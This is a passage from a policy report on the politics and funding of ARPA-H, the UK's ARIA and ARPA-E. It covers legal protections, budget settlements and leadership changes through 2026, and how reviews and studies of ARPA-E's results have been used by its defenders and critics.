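This evidence suggests that the government redirected ARPA-H mainly by starting new programmes, and cancelled little. That disrupts researchers less in the short term, but the effect grows with time. By May 2026, 16 of the 37 active programmes (43 per cent) were less than a year old. If programmes last about five years, those from 2023 and 2024 will finish in 2028 and 2029, and managers hired since 2025 will have chosen most of their replacements. The agency could then stop funding a field that Biden's managers favoured without cancelling any programmes.

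### The agency's account and its critics'

In her introduction to the FY2027 justification, Jackson describes a maturing agency that has invested more than $3 billion and launched over two dozen programmes. "When projects fail to meet milestones, we end them quickly," she writes, adding that the agency moves the money to more promising work. She presents ending programmes as a sign that the model is working.

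Her critics would answer that the administration did not cite missed milestones as its reason in 2025. The Massachusetts lawmakers accused it of wasting federal investment by ending the hub's work just as the hub was producing results. ArentFox Schiff sees a clearer focus for the agency but warns that the cuts to staff and programmes may delay or narrow some research.

ARPA-H's budget justification partly supports the critics. It says that program managers are free to find the best opportunities, with no money set aside in advance for particular fields. But it also says that they design programmes to "align with administration priorities", and calls the agency "a critical engine for the Secretary's vision for a healthier future". Managers can do both only when the best opportunities match the administration's priorities. Agencies tend to flatter whoever is in power in their budget justifications,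 so the wording may exaggerate how closely managers follow those priorities.

The achievements that ARPA-H advertises under Jackson come largely from programmes that began under her predecessor. They include regrowing a severed optic nerve, regenerating cartilage with one injection, and getting a 20-bed emergency department back online 34 minutes after a ransomware attack, all from programmes that began in 2023 or early 2024. Results like these give new leaders good reason to let inherited programmes finish, though not necessarily to fund the next stage of the same research.

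## How ARIA's legal protection and its funding fared under new governments

President Trump dismissed ARPA-H's director within four weeks of taking office. British ministers could not easily do the same at ARIA, because the law that created it limits their power over its executives. That law also stops them from closing the agency quickly, but it does little to protect its funding. ARIA has been through two changes of prime minister, in 2024 and 2026, and is not known to have lost any funding because of either.

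### The ten-year bar

The UK Parliament's ten-year bar on dissolving ARIA by regulations ends on 24 February 2032. After that, a minister could dissolve the agency this way, but would first have to consult it. The regulations could transfer ARIA's staff and contracts to another body and compensate anyone who lost money because it closed.

People sometimes describe this as a ten-year mandate, but ARIA does not expire in 2032. If ministers do nothing, it carries on.

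Parliament can still repeal the Act before the bar ends. A government with a secure majority in the House of Commons can usually pass the bills it wants, although the House of Lords could delay a repeal by about a year. A government could also abolish or merge ARIA along with other public bodies. In 2011 the coalition government passed the Public Bodies Act, which let ministers abolish or merge dozens of bodies by order, including some that Parliament had created by law.

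A minister who wanted to close ARIA before 2032 would still have to find parliamentary time for a bill and defend it in public, to save roughly 0.01 per cent of government spending. Most ministers would probably find it easier to cut the agency's funding than to close it.

### Control over ARIA's leaders

Non-executive members must form a majority of ARIA's board. Ministers appoint the chair and most of the other non-executive members. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser has a seat automatically.

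Ministers also chose the first chief executive, Ilan Gur, but under the Act the chair chooses his successors. The chair must consult the other non-executives and obtain the minister's consent, which the minister can refuse only for national security reasons. A chief executive can serve at most two terms of up to five years each.

The weak point in ARIA's legal protection is the chair, whom ministers can replace with someone closer to their own views. The new chair would then set the chief executive's objectives and choose the next chief executive. A government could therefore change ARIA's leadership in two steps, though both would be public.

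Ministers have a less obvious power over ARIA through pay. The agency needs a minister's consent to the pay and terms of all its staff, and the Act allows the minister to refuse on grounds other than national security. ARIA recruits from technology companies and pays accordingly. Its chief executive's salary is between £380,000 and £385,000, and the median employee received about £93,000 in 2025–26, according to ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025—26* (2026). A government that disliked public salaries this high could make it much harder for ARIA to hire programme directors, without interfering in any programme.

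### Tolerance of failure and freedom of information

The Act allows ARIA to "give particular weight" to the possible benefits of research that "carries a high risk of failure", but does not require it to. Matt Clifford, ARIA's first chair, has often called this provision a mandate to take risks, though the wording is weaker than that. It also does not oblige ministers or the Treasury to be patient.

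The clause is still useful as a defence. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending for Parliament, audits ARIA every year, and it would find it hard to criticise the agency for taking risks that Parliament had expressly allowed. Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2025) that the clause had helped ARIA deal with its auditors and shape its culture. He thought other innovation funders would struggle to take similar risks without such a clause.

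ARIA is also exempt from freedom of information law, which lets members of the public request documents from public bodies. The law applies to bodies on a list, and Parliament left ARIA off that list rather than writing an exemption into ARIA's own Act. The exemption is fairly fragile because ministers can add bodies of this kind to the list by order under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, without amending ARIA's Act.

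The exemption is also incomplete. ARIA answers requests under separate rules on environmental information, as ARIA's *Environmental Information Regulations 2004 (“EIR”) Request* (2025) shows. In that case, someone asked how the agency was meeting its legal duty to protect biodiversity. People can also ask ARIA's sponsor department for papers the department holds.

Successive governments have argued that handling freedom of information requests would slow down a small agency. Clifford added that ARIA already publishes far more about its programmes than the law would require. But the Commons committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, pointed out to him that DARPA is subject to freedom of information law. An agency that chooses what to publish can also leave out whatever embarrasses it. The exemption saves staff time, but it makes it easy for critics to accuse ARIA of hiding something whenever things go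 wrong.

### What ministers can still do

The Act gives ministers no general power to tell ARIA what to research. They can give it binding orders on grounds of national security, and they can demand almost any information they need to oversee it. Their main power is over the grant, whose conditions can require ARIA to repay money with interest. A condition that limited spending on a particular subject could have much the same effect as an order.

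A court might stop a minister from cutting ARIA's grant to nothing before 2032. In *Padfield* (1968), the judges held that a minister must not use a discretionary power to defeat the purpose of the Act that granted it. ARIA's supporters could argue that ending the grant was a way of dissolving the agency despite the ten-year bar. Nobody has tested this argument for ARIA, and judges are usually reluctant to rule on how a government spends its money. A cut that left the agency open with half its budget would be much harder to challenge.

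Britain also has no equivalent of the US Impoundment Control Act. When Parliament approves ARIA's budget for the year, it sets an upper limit, so ministers can legally provide less.

### Money until 2026, protection until 2032

ARIA's first funding plan covered a much shorter period than its legal protection. *UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gets the green light*, a 2022 summary by the law firm Marks & Clerk, describes a budget of at least £800 million for the first four years. In November 2024, Lord Drayson, a former Labour science minister, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that the money ran to 2026 but that Parliament would not review the agency until 2033. He asked Clifford how "on earth" ARIA would secure its funding in between.

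Drayson was right that, for about six years, ministers would be unable to dissolve ARIA by regulations but would not have promised to fund it. His dates were slightly wrong. He seems to have counted ten years from January 2023, when ARIA opened, but the period began when the Act became law, eleven months earlier. The Act also does not require a review at the end of the period.

Clifford replied that the coming spending review would be very important and that ARIA had support across the parties. Drayson then asked how ARIA would persuade the Treasury that its discoveries would lead to growth in Britain, when investors abroad had so often developed British inventions. Gur talked about the potential value of the programmes and the researchers they were attracting, but Drayson told him he was "not convinced".

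### Why the 2024 election made this urgent

Boris Johnson's Conservative government passed the Act that created ARIA, after his adviser Dominic Cummings had campaigned for an agency of this kind. Labour won the general election of July 2024 while ARIA was still launching its first programmes, so the new government would decide whether to renew its funding before the agency had results.

Labour had supported the idea of the agency in 2021 but tried to amend the bill so that ARIA would concentrate on reaching net zero greenhouse gas emissions and be subject to freedom of information law. Onwurah, then a Labour spokeswoman on science, led much of that effort. Labour objected to how much freedom ARIA would have, which suggested that a Labour government was more likely to redirect the agency than abolish it.

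In August 2024 the new ministers shelved £1.3 billion of spending on AI and computing that they had inherited from the Conservatives, including £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. They said the Conservatives had announced these projects without setting aside the money. The decision came from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which also sponsored ARIA. ARIA was safer because it already had a budget, but that budget ran only until March 2026.

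ARIA also had an ally in the department. Patrick Vallance, the new science minister, had sat on its first board because he was the Government Chief Scientific Adviser when the agency opened. He left that job about two months later, and Onwurah recalled that his advice at the time was to "leave ARIA alone."

Vallance's appointment must have made it easier to argue for ARIA. Clifford was well connected too, having advised both Conservative and Labour governments on AI. It is hard to tell how much either man affected the outcome, because the new government had other reasons to keep the agency. It wanted economic growth, and ARIA had spent so little that closing it would have saved almost nothing that year.

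DSIT also backed ARIA in a public dispute. In 2025 the agency's research on ways to cool the climate, a small part of its work, attracted fierce criticism and a good deal of misinformation, but none of the projects closed. Clifford told MPs that the secretary of state had given an "extremely robust defence" of ARIA's independence, and he called the episode a crucial test.

### The settlement of June 2025

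The spending review of June 2025 promised ARIA at least £1 billion, but accounts differ on the period it covers. Wikipedia's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency* gives 2025 to 2029, while Onwurah described it to the Commons committee as £1 billion over five years. That would average £250 million a year if the period is four years, or £200 million a year if it is five.

Clifford called the settlement an increased commitment and a sign of the government's confidence. It was generous compared with what ARIA had been spending, but at best a quarter more than the original plan of £800 million over four years. If the money has to last five years, the yearly average is still £200 million, the same as in the original plan, and inflation will reduce its value.

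By then it was clear that ARIA would not spend most of its first £800 million in time. The table gives ARIA's figures for its last two financial years, which end on 31 March.

| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | £30.7m | £152.3m |
| Spending on research | £16.5m | £128.5m |
| New research agreements signed | £295m | £221m |
| Research agreements in force at year end | £295.0m | £514.1m |

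Total spending over the two years was £183 million, less than a quarter of £800 million. In September 2025, Onwurah asked whether MPs should worry that ARIA was spending too little. Gur said no, because the agency had needed time to hire its first programme directors and would pay out the money it had committed over several years. Clifford blamed some of the delay on long notice periods. He said ARIA could not legally open without a chief finance officer, and the person it chose had to work out their notice first.

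### How the yearly money works

Spending reviews set out planned funding for ARIA, which the agency does not receive as a lump sum. Parliament approves a spending limit for the agency each year (£183.9 million for 2025–26), and ARIA draws the money from its sponsor department as needed.

The agency spent £31.7 million less than that limit. It does not try to spend the whole amount, since its programme directors may stop projects during the year. But British public bodies cannot usually keep unspent money, so the department or the Treasury may use it for something else, whereas ARPA-E's research money never expires and can be spent in a later year. Repeated underspending would also give ministers an easy reason to lower ARIA's limit.

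ARIA has more freedom than most public bodies in how it uses the grant. Kit Malthouse, a Conservative member of the Commons committee and a former minister, told Clifford and Gur that in his experience officials use each request for cash to supervise what a body is doing. Clifford said that the government had approved a single business case for the whole agency, so nobody reviews individual programmes when ARIA asks for money. Malthouse also asked whether DSIT had demanded savings during the year, when the Treasury was looking for them everywhere. Neither Clifford nor Gur knew of any such demand.

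This arrangement depends on agreements between ARIA, its sponsor department and the Treasury. The Act does not require it, and officials could change it without a vote.

ARIA also faces a risk because it signs research agreements that last several years and relies on future grants to pay for them, whereas ARPA-E sets aside the full cost of a project at the start. At the end of March 2026, ARIA had £514.1 million of research agreements in force. It had recorded about £145 million of research spending over the previous two years, so it probably still had to pay out around £370 million, or about two years of its entire budget.

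If a minister then halved the spending limit to £92 million, ARIA would have £68 million left for research, assuming staff and other running costs stayed at about £24 million, as in 2025–26. It would need about £123 million a year to pay the £370 million if that fell due evenly over three years. ARIA could start nothing new and would have to end or shrink many existing projects, even though the ten-year bar would still be in force.

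The size of these commitments may also discourage a sudden cut, because ministers would have to explain why research teams across the country were losing their funding. It would be easier to reduce funding gradually, by letting the agreements run out and providing too little money to replace them.

### New people at the top

Gur announced in 2025 that he would leave. He had always expected ARIA to change chief executives regularly, and said that the spending review had given his successor some certainty about funding. The search attracted 330 applicants. Clifford appointed Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist who had run DARPA's office for information technology and cyber security. She took over on 2 February 2026.

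Fisher's appointment was the first under the rule that lets the chair, rather than a minister, choose the chief executive. Her term runs until 1 February 2031, and the next general election must take place by August 2029. A new government would therefore take office during her term, and could itself remove her only on grounds of national security.

Other senior people left in the same year. The chief finance and operating officer stepped down in March, and the agency appointed an interim finance chief. Strive Masiyiwa, a telecoms entrepreneur, resigned from the board in May after just over a year. ARIA added changes in key personnel to its list of main operational risks. None of these departures seems political, but they left the agency with a fairly new team when the government changed.

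### The Burnham government and a new department

Labour stayed in power when Andy Burnham formed a new government in 2026, but ARIA lost its best-placed ally, Patrick Vallance. He had stepped down as science minister by late July, according to *Patrick Vallance returns as AI taskforce chair* (Saran, 2026). His new job as taskforce chair gave him influence over AI policy, but he was no longer responsible for ARIA.

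The government then closed DSIT and moved responsibility for ARIA to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). BIST is ARIA's third sponsor department since the agency opened in January 2023. DSIT had replaced the first, an earlier business department, within weeks of ARIA's launch.

The change of department had little legal effect. The Act gives powers to "the Secretary of State" without naming a department, so the government did not need to amend it. ARIA is also legally separate from the Crown, and it kept its own staff, property and contracts. If ARIA had been an office inside DSIT, BIST could have merged it with another team or closed it.

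ARIA's informal protections are less secure. Clifford praised DSIT's officials for respecting "the spirit of the ARIA Act" as well as its wording, and much of the agency's freedom came from that attitude. BIST has to decide whether to do the same. A department responsible for business and trade may also expect commercial results sooner than a science department would, though there is no evidence so far that BIST has demanded them.

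### The chair's departure

Almost immediately, on 31 July 2026, officials in the new department learned that Clifford, ARIA's chair, planned to join Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude AI models. Because ARIA funds AI research, he would have a clear conflict of interest. In August officials agreed safeguards that would let him do both jobs, including a rule that he take no part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic.

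The appointment became public on 2 September. Two days later Onwurah wrote to the government with questions about it, and on 6 September Clifford decided to resign. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) quotes him saying he did not want the new job to become "a distraction from Aria's incredible work". The criticism continued after he resigned, and *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) notes that MPs wanted to know how officials had cleared the arrangement.

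Chris McDonald, the new science minister, replied to Onwurah on 18 September. According to McDonald (2026), Clifford would stay until 6 November to give ARIA time to prepare for his departure. Until then, the agency could not agree any partnership with Anthropic, and it had to report to BIST every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald also asked officials to look at ways to strengthen how the department handles conflicts of interest.

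The fortnightly reports were a reasonable response to a real conflict and covered only that issue. But they brought ARIA under closer supervision than before, when Gur had met DSIT's senior official responsible for science every month or two. An agency can lose some of its independence through lapses of this kind, even if ministers had no plan to reduce it.

The resignation also lets ministers choose a new chair now. Clifford's term was due to run until August 2030, and they would have had to dismiss him in public to replace him sooner. The new chair will set Fisher's objectives and appoint the other executives, including a permanent finance chief. If ministers want ARIA to be more cautious, or to concentrate on industries they favour, this appointment is their best chance to achieve that without changing the law.

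ARIA will also enter its next funding negotiation without the two people who were best placed to help it in 2025. Labour had planned another spending review for 2027, which could revise the later years of the £1 billion settlement.

### The dispute over US partners

On 8 September, the day after Clifford announced his resignation, members of the Lords committee questioned Fisher about ARIA's partnerships with US firms. She argued that the benefits outweighed the risks and that keeping science companies in Britain was "not only Aria's responsibility", according to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026).

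The Act expressly allows ARIA to fund work outside the United Kingdom, but requires it to consider how its work will benefit the country. In 2025–26, 14.6 per cent of its research awards by value, or about £32 million, went to recipients in 16 other countries. ARIA does not give a separate figure for the United States. A minister told Parliament in June that more than 80 per cent of the agency's funding went to teams based in the UK, according to Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2026).

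Some of the partners are investors or organisations that help scientists start companies. ARIA requires them to do their ARIA-funded work in Britain and to set up a British operation if they do not have one. It does not invest in their funds. One partner, Fifty Years, has supported 86 scientists and engineers in Britain, who have formed 26 companies and raised more than £7.5 million. Gur said in 2025 that seven organisations had opened British subsidiaries in connection with ARIA's programmes.

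ARIA also tries to recover some of the value of discoveries that leave the country. If researchers license their intellectual property to a company outside the UK, Britain receives an extra royalty.

These rules address only part of the objection. A new company can start in Britain with ARIA's help, raise its first large investment in California and move there two years later. The royalty may be small compared with the jobs and tax revenue that leave with the company. Stricter rules could make such moves less common, but they might also keep out investors and researchers that Britain lacks. Many of the companies are too young to show which effect is larger.

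The dispute matters for ARIA's independence because ministers could act on it without changing the Act. For example, BIST could make its grant conditional on ARIA spending 95 per cent of its money in Britain. It could also set conditions on regional spending. In 2025, Commons committee members complained that more than half of ARIA's funding went to London and the South East, and less than 1 per cent to the West Midlands. In 2025–26, London, the South East and the East of England together received about two-thirds of the value of ARIA's awards, and the West Midlands received 1 per cent. Conditions on where ARIA spends its money might be popular, but each one would limit a programme director's freedom to fund the best team.

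### ARIA's budget at the end of 2026

None of the changes in 2026 is known to have altered ARIA's allocation. DSIT had allocated the grant for 2026–27 by 8 July, when Fisher signed the accounts. McDonald's letter in September dealt with Clifford's conflict of interest and mentioned no change to the agency's funding.

The government's autumn Budget is a more serious threat, because it included cuts to capital spending. The Treasury counts research as capital spending, along with buildings and equipment. In 2025–26 all but about £0.2 million of ARIA's £183.9 million spending limit was capital, including the money for salaries. So a cut to BIST's capital budget could affect almost everything ARIA does.

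In early December it was not clear whether ARIA would lose any money as a result. BIST could protect ARIA and take the savings from other projects. Or it could cut ARIA's limit by the roughly £30 million the agency left unspent in 2025–26 and truthfully say that no current project would suffer, though this would leave less room for new programmes in later years.

The main dates now look like this:

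| What ends or changes | When |
|---|---|
| Settlement of at least £1 billion | 2029 or 2030 |
| Next general election | By August 2029 |
| Fisher's term as chief executive | 1 February 2031 |
| Bar on dissolving ARIA by regulations | 24 February 2032 |

The 2025 settlement shortened the gap that worried Drayson from about six years to two or three. The remaining gap will begin around the next election, so whoever wins will probably decide whether ARIA gets a third period of funding.

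The opposition parties' current views on ARIA are hard to establish. Clifford has repeatedly said that the agency has support across the parties, but he was its chair and had an interest in saying so. The Conservatives created the agency, and when Malthouse questioned Clifford and Gur in September 2025, he did not suggest closing it, though he was sceptical about their financial freedom and worried that programme directors might leave to join organisations they had funded. Tom Gordon, a Liberal Democrat on the same committee, asked how immigration rules affected ARIA's recruitment. These were individual MPs' questions and do not commit either party to a position.

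Reform UK had no MPs when Parliament passed the Act in 2022, so it was not part of the original agreement between the parties. The party led many opinion polls in 2025 and has promised large cuts to public spending. If a party hostile to ARIA won the next election and served a full term, it would still be in office in February 2032, when ministers could start to close the agency without a new Act.

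## Who defends these agencies, and with what evidence

If a party hostile to ARIA wins power in Britain, the agency will need defenders. ARPA-E has needed them since 2017, so its history shows most fully who defends such an agency and what evidence they use.

### The supporters

When the Trump administration proposed closing ARPA-E for the second time, 84 members of Congress signed a letter asking the House Appropriations Committee to keep funding it. Don Beyer, a Democrat from Virginia, and Carlos Curbelo, a Republican from Florida, led the effort, according to Daily Energy Insider. The members argued that public money had helped create the railways, aviation and biotechnology by paying for projects that industry would not have funded alone. About a fifth of the House signed, and signing a letter requires very little of a member.

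Senator Lamar Alexander, a Republican from Tennessee, had far more influence. He chaired the Senate subcommittee that wrote ARPA-E's budget during all four attempts to abolish it. He had also helped create the agency. In 2005 he and Jeff Bingaman, a Democratic senator, asked the National Academies how the United States could stay competitive, and the Academies' recommendations included creating ARPA-E. Local interest does not explain his support for ARPA-E in particular. Tennessee has one of the Energy Department's largest laboratories, at Oak Ridge, which gave him a local reason to defend the department's research, but the laboratory gets most of its money from other parts of the department.

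Universities and start-ups, which want the grants, lobby for these agencies. In June 2025 the Energy Sciences Coalition's *Statement in Support of ARPA-E* (2025) asked Congress for $500 million, when the administration had requested $200 million. Its 34 signatories included Princeton, MIT, several scientific societies and about a dozen small companies. VentureWell, which was then running ARPA-H's hub near Boston, also signed, as did Activate, a non-profit that helps scientists start companies. Ilan Gur founded Activate after leaving ARPA-E and before running ARIA, so former staff can remain useful allies long after their terms end.

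Investors gain because the government pays for the stage when a technology is most likely to fail. The American Energy Innovation Council, a business group whose leaders included Bill Gates, complained in 2015 that the government spent less on energy research than Americans spent on potato and tortilla chips, according to Inside Climate News' *ARPA-E on Track to Boost U.S. Energy, Report Says*.

Patient groups have played a similar part for ARPA-H. The Suzanne Wright Foundation campaigned for a health version of DARPA during Trump's first term. Bob Wright, a former head of the television network NBC, set up the foundation after his wife died of pancreatic cancer. In April 2026 Robles reported that a recently formed advocacy group was seeking a bigger budget for the agency. Patients with diseases that drug companies neglect have good reason to want a funder that takes risks.

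ARPA-E also has conservative supporters outside Congress. C3 Solutions, a group that promotes free-market climate policy, published a paper supporting the agency on 30 September 2026, while Congress was still working on the FY2027 budget. The paper, *ARPA-E* (2026), stresses competition with other countries, the agency's neutrality between technologies and its power to end projects that make no progress. Another conservative group, CRES Forum, has asked Congress to help new energy technologies reach commercial scale. Research funding suits such groups because it supports cleaner energy without new taxes or regulations.

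### The case against

ARPA-E's record gives some support to the main argument for abolition, that private investors should pay. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) found that 56 per cent of the 25 young companies the agency funded in 2010 had already raised venture capital. Fervo, one of the agency's best-known successes, generates electricity from underground heat and went public in 2026. It received $1.2 million from ARPA-E in 2019, but C3 Solutions acknowledges that the company developed much of its core technology with private capital.

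Supporters can reply that investors who back a company may still refuse to pay for its riskiest project. ARPA-E's money helped Fervo find out how water moves through fractured rock deep underground, a narrow problem that its whole method depended on. Investment firms have told US government auditors that they generally do not fund unproven technologies, and one company said it needed a return of at least 20 per cent a year. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that supports the agency, also calculated that start-ups with venture capital led only 14 per cent of the early grants and received only 19 per cent of the funds (ITIF).

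Critics also say that governments are bad at choosing technologies. Their usual example is Solyndra, a solar company that went bankrupt in 2011 after receiving a $535 million federal loan guarantee from a part of the Energy Department separate from ARPA-E. ARPA-E has had embarrassments too. In June 2025, the Energy Sciences Coalition put a sodium-ion battery factory in Michigan first on its list of the agency's recent successes. The company behind the factory, Natron Energy, closed later that year after failing to find investors for a much larger one in North Carolina. Grist blames that failure partly on Trump's re-election and the weaker interest in electric cars that followed.

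One failure is little evidence of how well ARPA-E chooses projects, since the agency expects most of them to fall short. A fair test would compare its projects with the ones it turned down, or with those another funder would have chosen. This comparison is much harder than listing successes or failures, and most of the evidence in these disputes doesn't include it.

### The 2017 review

The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) was the first outside review of the agency. Congress ordered it, and the Energy Department and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for it. The review drew on agency records, interviews and case studies. It also statistically compared ARPA-E with the department's Office of Science, which mainly funds basic research, and its office for renewable energy and efficiency, whose work is more applied.

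| | ARPA-E | Office of Science | Renewable energy and efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards that led to a publication | 44% | 27% | 18% |
| Awards that led to a patent | 13% | 2% | 5% |
| Funding per patent | $8.2m | $18.1m | $28.4m |

Some of ARPA-E's lead in these figures comes from differences in what the offices do. The Office of Science funds work such as physics research on the structure of matter, which produces little to patent. ARPA-E also gave larger and slightly longer awards than the Office of Science, and once the analysis adjusted for this, the two published at the same rate. The renewable energy office is a fairer comparison, and ARPA-E's lead over it in patents held up in the analysis. But the two attract different applicants, and ARPA-E encourages its teams to file patents, which may explain part of that lead.

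About a quarter of the teams or technologies had received follow-on funding. ARPA-E had announced that 45 projects had raised more than $1.25 billion from private sources. But the reviewers had only about three years of completed projects to study, and said nobody could yet properly compare costs and benefits. They concluded that ARPA-E "is not failing and is not in need of reform", which is a weaker verdict than saying it had succeeded. According to the National Academies, Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, had warned the reviewers that an agency of this kind has "no viable metrics for judging success".

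The reviewers were more confident about how ARPA-E chooses projects. They reported strong evidence that its projects did at least as well as those it would have funded had its programme directors followed outside reviewers' scores more closely. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, by Goldstein and Kearney (2024), grew out of this part of the work.

A rejected project leaves no results to compare. If a director picks a low-scoring proposal and it does well, nobody learns how the high-scoring proposal it displaced would have done. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) argues that, in research funding generally, outcomes cannot show how well a funder chose if they exist only for funded projects. The 2017 evidence suggests that discretion did no obvious harm among the projects ARPA-E funded, but it does not show that the agency's directors picked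 the best ones.

### The 2026 review and the $15.2 billion

The second review came out on 20 August 2026. Congress requested it in the Energy Act of 2020 and allowed the reviewers to recommend closing the agency. Instead they judged ARPA-E "indispensable", in the words of their chair, Gary Marchant. Lowry (2026) reports in *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* that they wanted Congress to triple the money for SCALEUP from about $40 million to $120 million, on top of the agency's existing budget. SCALEUP helps earlier award winners prepare their technologies for the market.

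ARPA-E paid for this review. The National Academies disclosed that two committee members had conflicts of interest. One advised an investment firm that had backed companies funded by ARPA-E, and the other oversaw laboratory staff with current ARPA-E awards. The National Academies judged that they could not find equally qualified people without such ties. That may well be true, because the people who understand a specialised funder best have usually worked for it, received its money or invested in its projects. Critics can still reasonably ask for a second opinion from people with less at stake.

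According to Hiar, the review found that ARPA-E's $4.2 billion had led to at least 173 new companies, which had raised a further $15.2 billion from private investors. Both totals had already appeared in AAU's *ARPA-E* (2026), a sheet that the Association of American Universities produced for its lobbying in March, five months earlier, so the review did not discover them. The universities, however, credit the $15.2 billion to ARPA-E's projects in general, not only to the new companies. That attribution is more plausible because many of the agency's awards went to companies that already existed.

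Private investors have put $15.2 billion in follow-on funding into teams ARPA-E supported, about $3.60 for every dollar the agency spent. This is money investors paid in and may lose, not a return on the government's money. It also includes money the same teams would have raised without ARPA-E. If they would have raised $10 billion anyway, the agency's contribution was $5.2 billion.

By September 2026, C3 Solutions put private follow-on funding for ARPA-E projects at nearly $20 billion, all of it raised by 293 of more than 1,750 projects, or about one in six. The total had grown by almost $5 billion between figures published six months apart. A few very large deals can change it substantially, and those deals depend on financial markets as well as on ARPA-E.

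The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Additional Action Would Assist the Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2026) found that ARPA-E did not check what its award holders reported about how they used their inventions, and had no record of site visits for nine of the 20 awards sampled. The auditors examined whether companies manufactured their inventions in the United States, and did not examine the follow-on funding figures. They chose the 20 awards by judgement, so the results may not apply to the rest. ARPA-E agreed to do more checking.

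The 2026 review also tried to measure effects beyond the agency's own projects. For around 40 per cent of awards, later patents clustered significantly more around the same technology, which suggests that other inventors had followed ARPA-E into the field. Just over half of awards showed no significant change. The 40 per cent figure is encouraging, but programme directors look for fields that are ready to grow, and one who chose well would see the same clustering even if the award attracted nobody.

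### Winners and rejected applicants

The reviewers' strongest evidence was a comparison of companies that won ARPA-E awards with companies that applied and lost. In the years after the award, the winners gained more patents and more follow-on funding. This is a better comparison than one with companies that never applied, because both groups wanted the money. But ARPA-E picked the winners because it thought they were better, so they might have outperformed the others even without the awards.

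Differences in earlier investment could make ARPA-E seem to have a large effect even if it had none. In the 2010 group, 56 per cent of winning start-ups had already raised venture capital, compared with 18 per cent of the rejected ones. Suppose that a company with earlier investment has a 60 per cent chance of raising more, that a company without it has a 20 per cent chance, and that an ARPA-E award makes no difference to either. About 42 per cent of the winners would then raise money later, compared with 27 per cent of the rejected companies.

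Goldstein and colleagues addressed this problem with data on 1,287 US clean-technology start-ups founded between 2005 and 2010, including the 25 that ARPA-E funded in 2010. They controlled for each company's age, field, earlier patents and earlier venture capital. The rejected applicants in the study were good ones that ARPA-E had publicly encouraged but did not fund.

After their awards, the ARPA-E companies filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar start-ups. Rejected applicants and start-ups funded by the renewable energy office had no such advantage, so public money alone probably does not explain the difference.

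But ARPA-E's companies were no more likely than similar start-ups to survive, be bought or go public, and they did not raise significantly more venture capital. Because there were only 25 companies, the data were consistent with their raising anything from 30 per cent less than similar firms to five times as much. The result still undercuts supporters' claim, made three years earlier in ITIF (2017), that firms with ARPA-E funding raised more private capital than other clean-energy start-ups.

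The rejected applicants did much worse than either group, raising about a tenth as much venture capital as similar companies that had not applied. So winners did better than rejected applicants, but no better than non-applicants. There are at least two explanations. ARPA-E may attract unusually risky companies, most of which would struggle without an award, and its awards may bring the winners up to the average. Or its staff may be good at spotting the weaker applicants, in which case the awards may do little for the winners. Goldstein and colleagues could not tell how much each contributed, and the 2026 comparison has the same problem.

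Researchers can measure the effect of grants better when a funder ranks its applicants, because they can compare companies just above the funding cut-off with those just below it. The two groups are probably very similar, so a sudden difference in their later success is likely to come from the grant. In *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, Howell (2014) made this comparison for the Energy Department's grants to small businesses. She found that a grant raised a company's chance of getting venture capital from 10 to 19 per cent. This is good evidence that public grants to energy start-ups can attract private money that would not have come otherwise, which weakens the argument for leaving everything to investors.

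It does not show that ARPA-E's more hands-on approach works better than an ordinary grant. ARPA-E is hard to study in this way because its directors do not have to follow a ranking, a freedom that makes the model distinctive but removes the cut-off Howell relied on. The agency could instead choose at random among a few proposals that its directors considered equally good, then track both the funded and the rejected projects for ten years or more.

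ARPA-E's effect on what scientists study may be easier to detect. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compares the publications of scientists who won grants with those of similar scientists who did not. The winners' research moved closer to the topic of the grant, and the shift was largest for ARPA-E. Some winners may have been planning to change direction anyway. But if the result is right, the agency is good at drawing researchers into a field, even where it is hard to show what they achieve there.

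### Whether the evidence changed any votes

The National Academies published their first review of ARPA-E in June 2017, but it is hard to find a vote that the review clearly changed. The House voted to end the agency a month later. It changed its position in 2018, around the time of the 84-member letter, but higher spending limits may explain the change. In the Senate, Alexander had supported the agency since before it existed.

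Good evidence was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient to protect an agency's budget. ARPA-H kept its full $1.5 billion when Congress set its FY2026 budget, although it was far too young to have a long-term record. ARPA-E lost almost a quarter of its budget despite 16 years of results and a favourable review.

The Energy Department's response to the second review also suggests that evidence has limited influence, because officials can accept everything in a favourable review and still prefer to spend the money on something else. In a statement to Grist, the department praised ARPA-E for backing "breakthrough, high-risk technologies" and defended the proposed cut as "fiscal discipline".

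Anna Goldstein, one of the researchers who knew ARPA-E best, said in 2020 that ARPA agencies have focused missions and that there was "no evidence to suggest this model would work well" for general science and technology, according to the University of Cambridge. Less than two years later, Britain's Parliament still created ARIA without limiting it to a single field. Each ARIA programme does have a specific goal, which may answer part of her objection.

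Favourable reviews probably do more to keep an agency's existing supporters than to win new ones. The 2026 National Academies committee could have recommended closing ARPA-E, and Republican supporters would have found that very hard to ignore. A favourable review gives them a respectable source to cite, so they can defend the agency without seeming to defend a local interest or a Democratic energy policy.

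The recommendation on SCALEUP is so specific that it tests whether reviews influence Congress more clearly than earlier reviews did. If Congress gives that programme $120 million, the review will be much of the reason. An ordinary increase in ARPA-E's budget would be harder to attribute to the review.

### Results, geography or size

There are three common explanations for ARPA-E's survival: it produced results, its awards reached nearly every state, or its budget was too small to be worth a fight. All three predict that Congress would have kept the agency between 2018 and 2021, so Congress's decision to keep it cannot show which is right.

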